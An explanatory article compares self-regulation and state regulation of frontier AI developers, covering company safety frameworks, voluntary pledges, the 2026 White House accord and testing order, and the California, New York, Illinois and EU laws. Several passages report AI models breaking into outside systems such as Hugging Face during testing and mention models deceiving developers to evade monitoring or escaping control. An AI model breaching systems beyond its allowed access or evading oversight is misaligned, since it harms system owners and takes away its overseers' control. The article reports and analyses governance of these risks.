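# Self-regulation and state regulation of frontier AI developers

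## What self-regulation and state regulation of AI developers mean

Under self-regulation, the companies that build AI models write their own safety rules, apply them and decide what happens when they break them. Under state regulation, a public authority does some or all of this work and can impose legal penalties. How to divide the work matters most for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for, which safeguards are sufficient and when to put a model on sale. California, New York and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to these decisions, and many proposals for going further combine company rules with state authority.

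### From training to release

A developer that has just trained a model knows only roughly what it can do. Before release, the developer has to find out, decide whether any of the model's abilities are dangerous and put protections in place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Staff first work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. They then run "early warning evaluations", giving the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect what outsiders could build with it. If the model comes close to a danger threshold, the company prepares security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring how people use it. Staff test these protections,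 and the company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Harm can also start before release. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in 2026, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) therefore calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

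### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's own written plan for these decisions. It lists the dangers the company tests for, the thresholds it uses, and the safeguards each threshold triggers. METR, a research organisation, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment. Nine state conditions for stopping a release, and eight state conditions for stopping a model's development.

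The thresholds are written descriptions of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice with only basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. Models at High need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI plans to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

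At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. In some circumstances Anthropic must also commission an outside review. The reviewers publish their opinion but cannot veto the decision.

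Much therefore depends on the company's own judgement. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Neither company puts a number on its standard, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. This is partly because scientists have no agreed way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. But relying on judgement means that two companies could apply similar frameworks to similar models and reach opposite decisions.

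### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI developers began publishing safety frameworks in the same period that they made voluntary pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for security risks before release, have outsiders do some of the testing, and protect their model weights. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September.

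Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

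Neither set of pledges carried a legal penalty, nor did the accord that companies signed with the White House in 2026. The frameworks nevertheless gained legal weight when lawmakers largely adopted the practice, which the companies had invented. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

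### Setting standards, monitoring and punishing

Any regulator, public or private, sets standards, monitors whether companies meet them, and punishes companies that do not. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, similarly divides its plan into standards, oversight and accountability. Different bodies can perform these three tasks, and much of the disagreement about AI regulation concerns which ones companies can safely perform themselves.

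| Arrangement | Sets standards | Monitors compliance | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The developer | The developer, with outside reviewers it chooses | The developer; otherwise only customers, staff and public opinion |
| Enforced self-regulation | The developer, on topics the law lists | The state, often through the developer's own reports or an auditor | The state |
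| Supervised private body | An industry-funded body, subject to a public agency's approval | The private body | The private body, with the agency able to step in |
| Public agency | The agency | The agency's inspectors | The agency and the courts |

The usual model for a supervised private body is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them and can fine them or bar them from the business. Every broker-dealer must belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Courts and insurers can also do some of the regulating. A court that awards damages after an accident in effect decides what the company should have done, and an insurer can make safeguards a condition of cover.

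A company can be subject to several arrangements at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

### Why a company's own incentives may fall short

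A catastrophe would ruin a developer's reputation and possibly the company, so developers have good reason to avoid one. The economic case for outside rules is that this incentive is too weak, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay to finish a safeguard would cost a developer $400 million in sales and lower the probability of a $500 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. A disaster of that size is not far-fetched, since OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The delay would avert $500 billion × 0.002 = $1 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, perhaps because victims would struggle to prove what caused it, the delay would save it only $200 million in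 expected damages, less than the $400 million in lost sales.

Customers might correct this by paying more for safer models, but they mostly cannot tell which models are safer. Thomas points out that details of training data, safety tests and capability assessments are either proprietary or know-how that only insiders have. Officials face the same difficulty when they write or enforce rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which would use the companies' expertise but have independent parties check their safety claims.

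Competition makes the problem worse, even for a company with good intentions. If a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard, attackers can use the rival's model. The $400 million delay in the earlier example might then avert only a tenth of the harm, or $100 million, so even a developer that counted every victim's loss as its own would find waiting too expensive. If both companies waited, the delay would avert the full $1 billion and neither would lose customers to the other. Economists call this a collective action problem, because all the companies would benefit from acting together but any company that acts alone does worse.

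Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless all the relevant companies adopt them.

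Anthropic's argument is a forecast about rivals, since it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Thomas, however, thinks competition is already eroding safety work and cites OpenAI's shorter testing times. A binding rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious among the companies it covers. It would do less about a competitor in a country without such a rule, which is why Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards.

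### Three kinds of rule

Whoever writes the standards must also choose their form. A rule can prescribe a particular safeguard. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that this "kill switch" was among the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. An inspector can check for a prescribed safeguard fairly easily, but it may turn out to be the wrong safeguard. Anthropic's first framework required testers to spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's full abilities. The company dropped this and similar specifics in 2024 because research could make fixed methods obsolete.

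A rule can instead prescribe a result and let the company choose the means. Anthropic has recommended roughly this kind of rule for the industry, under which the developer of a model that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that the model will not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. The developer may use filters, identity checks or anything else that works. But nobody can observe a small change in the probability of a rare disaster, and a regulator might have to run its own tests to verify the argument. Anthropic concedes that people may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

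The remaining option, management-based regulation, prescribes a process. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers listed topics, including how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law does not set those thresholds. Officials don't have to decide what makes a model safe before checking whether the framework exists and whether the company followed it, and the rule does not go out of date when the technology changes. However, a company could choose lenient thresholds, follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

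### A model at the threshold

To illustrate these differences, suppose that a developer has trained a new model, and its tests show that the model has reached the company's own danger threshold for cyberattacks. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. The company's framework prohibits releasing the model until its safeguards are adequate. The filters still let some harmful requests through, and the engineers want six more weeks to finish them. A rival is about to launch a comparable model, and nobody outside that rival company knows how good its safeguards are.

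Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. It also said that the company had delayed parts of the release to strengthen protections, which it now considered sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI had planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model too, but it wrote the threshold and made the final judgement on the safeguards itself. Still, the delay shows that a developer will sometimes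 hold back a valuable product under its own rules.

In the hypothetical case, the rival's launch puts more strain on those rules. The executives could wait the six weeks, or open the model only to a small group of vetted users. They could also release it to everyone and argue that, with the rival's model on the market, theirs adds little danger. Existing frameworks leave some room for that argument. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether a misuse risk is acceptable. At Anthropic,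 a decision that relied heavily on such a comparison would need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

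## The case for letting developers police themselves

The Trump administration wants developers to keep making such decisions themselves. In September 2026 it and six companies agreed an accord that lists safety controls but creates no legal duties, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues more generally that American companies lead the world in AI and that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them".

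### What developers know and how fast they can act

After the signing, Trump himself pointed to the expertise required, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In an analysis summarised by the trade news site PPC Land (2026), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone may become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. Nguyen adds that if officials define dangerous models too narrowly, they will miss some, and if they define them too broadly, they will use up the time of the few people able to do the testing.

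Nguyen, though, treats this as a problem for the government to solve and supports giving it early access to models. The government also caused some of the shortage. Matthew Ferren, also of the Council, notes that Washington substantially cut its cybersecurity workforce in the 18 months before June 2026. The accord also calls for companies to hire outside auditors, which makes sense only if outsiders can examine the models. Developers' expertise is a good reason to involve them in writing and applying the rules, but a weaker reason to leave them in sole charge.

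The argument from speed is stronger. US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and collect objections before they can adopt it, and by then the models may have changed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier proposals on AI, according to Duball. A developer can tighten a filter or restrict access within days. OpenAI paused parts of the Astra project without a hearing or a new law. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, which can find serious flaws in widely used software, to a small group of partners. The federal government set up a testing scheme for such models almost two months later.

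However, a company can loosen a safeguard as quickly as it can tighten one. The speed argument also works mainly against laws that prescribe particular safeguards, since management-based regulation lets a company change a filter overnight.

### Reputation, existing law and the cost of rules

Supporters of self-regulation also point out that developers already have a lot to lose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". If Altman meant it, the prospect of outside shareholders was making OpenAI more careful without any regulator's help.

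General law also applies to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases over unsubstantiated claims about AI (BBB National Programs, *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, 2026). After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, claimants brought a class action under a California law against unauthorised computer access. Trump relies mainly on criminal law and expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse models.

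These laws leave a gap. The criminal cases Trump has in mind are against attackers, not against a developer whose filters were too weak to stop them. Consumer law punishes a company for misleading customers about its product, but a company that promises little can be careless without deceiving anyone. Both usually apply only after the event, too late to prevent a catastrophe. Fear for its reputation did not make OpenAI careful enough either, if a New York Times report that Basu cites is right. According to the report, executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

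Rules may also protect the companies that are already on top. Much of the cost of compliance, such as lawyers and documentation, is no lower for a small company, so Google can afford it more easily than a start-up can. This is a serious objection to detailed rules for everyone who builds AI, but a weaker one to California's SB 53, which reserves its most detailed requirements for large frontier developers.

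### Competition with China

Trump called off the signing of an earlier order on AI testing in May 2026. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

The reasoning is that American rules bind only some of the companies that could build a dangerous model. On this view, slowing those companies down would let Chinese developers catch up and add little safety, because the dangerous abilities would appear anyway in models that Washington cannot inspect. Craig McDonogh, a consultant whose analysis PPC Land reports, expects that Chinese labs would never submit their models to the US government. Ferren adds that other developers may soon match Mythos's hacking abilities, which alarmed officials.

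How much regulation would shrink the American lead over China depends on the rule. Suppose the government held every new American model for 30 days before release. The lead in released products would shrink by one month, but it would not shrink by another month with each new model, because the developer could train the next one during the review. A rule that stopped training would shrink the lead much more, since each pause would delay everything that came after it. The China argument is therefore strong against long pauses in development by one country alone, but fairly weak against a short test before release. Trump himself accepted a 30-day review in June, as long as companies could decline it.

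Some people who want to beat China think speed is not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the September meeting that the companies had to "win safely".

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the main document of American self-regulation. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

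The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. They would also prevent their models from breaking into other systems, which models from three signatories had recently done or nearly done in tests. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an independent outsider would check them again, and a committee of independent board members would oversee everyone involved and make sure problems were fixed.

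The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
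| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet all of these deadlines without anyone completing an audit, because the auditors' work has no deadline. The White House announced no penalty for breaking the accord and named no body to enforce it. Trump instead called the accord "morally binding". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

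The accord is still more specific than the pledges of 2023 and 2024, which companies kept unevenly. It requires an outside check and gives the board a defined role. Anyone can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

Several signatories want that or something like it. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start". OpenAI had gone further in June and proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, though it did not want regulators to decide whether a model could be deployed (CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026)). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.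 The White House seems to support pure self-regulation more firmly than some of the companies do.

### Voluntary testing under the June order

The government offers to test some models itself. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give it early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. On taking office, Trump had revoked a Biden-era requirement that developers share safety test results, and some of his officials had since compared their plans for oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A draft in May proposed a 90-day review. Industry figures including Sacks objected, and the final order allows up to 30 days.

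The process has three steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next and can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

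The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than a month. The agencies had until about 1 August to design the tests and the terms of access. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that because the tests are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and the public cannot comment on the criteria.

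### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The testing is formally voluntary. The order rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But companies may have good reasons to take part. TechTarget, a technology publisher, suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. Ferren expects the leading labs to cooperate partly to avoid stricter regulation later. Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme that most companies join tends to become the standard of care, meaning the level of caution expected of every company.

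The government also has powers that do not depend on the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs. Export controls legally restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, and companies cannot opt out of them. Within three days, Politico reported that the government might modify the action. Anthropic had told the European Commission even before the June order that it needed American permission to share Mythos, PPC Land reported, citing people familiar with the talks.

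Anthropic had already been in conflict with the government for months. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court blocked the measure as retaliation that violated the First Amendment.

This history underlies the main reservation about the June order held by Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute. Londoño called the order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed its voluntary form, but found the criteria for choosing models and trusted partners too vague. Londoño told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" because the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. In October, Londoño's *The Joint Commitment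 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

"Voluntary" therefore describes the accord and the text of the June order accurately, but it is misleading for the arrangement as a whole. Developers write their own rules, but officials can use other powers to intervene when they are worried about a model. This should trouble supporters of self-regulation in particular, because a company cannot plan around a decision with secret criteria as it could around a published rule, even a strict one. The public gains little certainty either, since officials may also choose not to intervene.

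### The model at the threshold

Under this regime, the developer in the earlier example, whose filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks, would still decide for itself when to release the model. The internal team should report the unfinished filters to the board committee, and the committee should make sure the company finishes them. An outside auditor might examine them too, but the company would not have to wait for the result. If the executives released the model early, they would break their own framework, but nobody could fine them for breaching the accord.

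The June order suits this case because the danger is hacking. The developer could offer the model to the government immediately. If the review took the full 30 days, it would end 12 days before the filters were ready. By then the testers might have found weaknesses that the engineers had missed, and the company could open the model to trusted partners while it finished the work. But the order would not allow officials to make the company wait the last 12 days, and the rival could skip the review and launch first. If the model had instead crossed a threshold for biological weapons, the order's tests would not cover the danger.

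Officials who thought the release reckless might still use export controls, as they did with Anthropic. The executives and the rival would both have to guess whether officials would do so.

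## The case for laws that hold developers to their own safety plans

A state can let developers write their own safety plans and still make it illegal to break them. California has done this since 1 January 2026, New York will start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will follow a year later. A company can read such a law in advance, which it cannot do with the classified criteria of the June order.

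### Where the idea comes from

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out one version, enforced self-regulation, in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes rules to suit its business, and a public agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company employs its own inspectors, and government officials mainly check that these inspectors are independent and thorough. The company faces legal penalties if it breaks the rules it wrote.

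In a 2003 article on management-based regulation, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain when a state should regulate a company's planning. Requiring a specific safeguard works if companies operate in similar ways, and requiring a specific result works if officials can measure the harm. Where companies differ and the harm is hard to measure, it makes more sense to require each company to study its own risks and act on what it finds.

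Coglianese and Crum (2025) applied this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that a guardrail helps only if officials know where the road runs, and that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for officials to know this. Developers also know more than regulators about their own systems. Coglianese and Crum would therefore require developers to identify possible failures, test for them, document the results and repeat the process as the technology changes.

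The part of this argument that rests on the variety of AI products fits frontier developers less well than it fits the AI industry as a whole. Coglianese and Crum have in mind everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their products are fairly similar, so officials could write one set of rules for them. The rest of the argument fits better, because the risk of a catastrophe is very hard to measure and developers know their own models best.

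Planning rules have had some success elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that made factories plan to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after similar rules for food producers. But they warn that companies may "go through the motions", producing the required documents without taking them seriously, so regulators or outside auditors need to check.

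### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which it defines by the computing power they use to train a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

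- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A hacker who closely directed a model through an attack would seem to fall outside this definition.

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its danger thresholds, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

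Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. They may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

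Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone or the damage reaches the catastrophic level. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model would probably not have qualified unless the model had deceived OpenAI in this way.

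The state learns about unreleased models mainly through summaries of the risks from using them internally. Large developers send these to the Office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office will produce an anonymised annual report on incidents.

Employees may know of dangers that a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the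 company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

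Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to stop a release. It also doesn't require an agency to approve the framework, which is a central part of Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought the two laws closer together, and she signed them in March 2026. Illinois then adopted most of the same duties in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues'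 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for company disclosures and whistleblower rules; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
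| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. It can issue regulations, including additional reporting and publication requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If developers publish vague reports, the office can ask for more detail without waiting for a new statute.

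### Europe's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets general duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act classes as having "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A company can't tell from these duties alone how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies may sign it and use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

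A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It applies the framework to each model and should go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before the model goes on sale in Europe, the company normally sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report covers the model's risks and safeguards and has to explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

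The AI Office therefore sees both the plan and the company's reasons for applying it as it did. It can question weak thresholds as well as broken commitments, whereas SB 53 lets California act only on broken commitments. According to CSIS, the European rules also cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current state law. But the company still proposes the level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office needs enough expertise to challenge that proposal.

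### Blueprints for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress turn the state laws into a national one. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because the states develop common rules first and Congress then adopts them. Much like Illinois's law, the federal law would require published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and annual audits. Companies would also have to track progress towards AI that speeds up its own development.

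OpenAI would add a requirement that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models before release. CAISI now tests models by agreement with developers, and mandatory testing would begin only once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

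Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. Khan (2026) compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan's paper is a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint and shares its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. An earlier Anthropic proposal, which CSIS ranks among the least strict it compared, focused on requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. At least one developer now supports much stronger government powers than the state laws contain.

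Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. Large developers would have to publish frameworks (DLA Piper, *US Federal*) and undergo audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. House Democrats opposed it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

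On 23 July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on part of the draft. It would set national standards for frameworks, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The House referred the bill to committees, where it was still pending in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

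### Whether federal law should override the states

Pre-emption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Its supporters argue that a catastrophe would cross state borders and that developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states without a new statute. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

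So far, the laws on frontier models are much less of a patchwork than this argument suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have established a de facto national standard. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), companies that already comply in California and New York should need only modest adjustments to meet the duties that Illinois shares with them. Other states could still pass conflicting laws.

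Opponents of pre-emption doubt that Congress will replace the state laws with anything adequate. Before signing SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. The Senate rejected a much broader override in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

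Even a good federal law could leave developers under neither state nor federal rules for a time. Khan points out that Congress can cancel state duties immediately, while the testing methods and qualified assessors that OpenAI's plan depends on could take years to develop.

SB 53 suggests a way around this. California may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could apply the same principle to every duty, overriding each state requirement only once its federal equivalent was working. The case for a single national law is fairly strong, but it does not justify overriding state laws before the national one is working.

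### Weak plans, faithfully followed

The main objection to this approach is that a developer can write a lenient plan and still comply by following it. It could set its threshold for cyberattacks so high that a model able to shut down a power grid would fall below it. Releasing that model would not break SB 53 as long as the developer described the risk honestly and filed its reports.

A law that sets minimum contents for safety plans helps with companies that would otherwise publish nothing, or too little. The California Legislature found that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" reporting voluntarily. But SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company could satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

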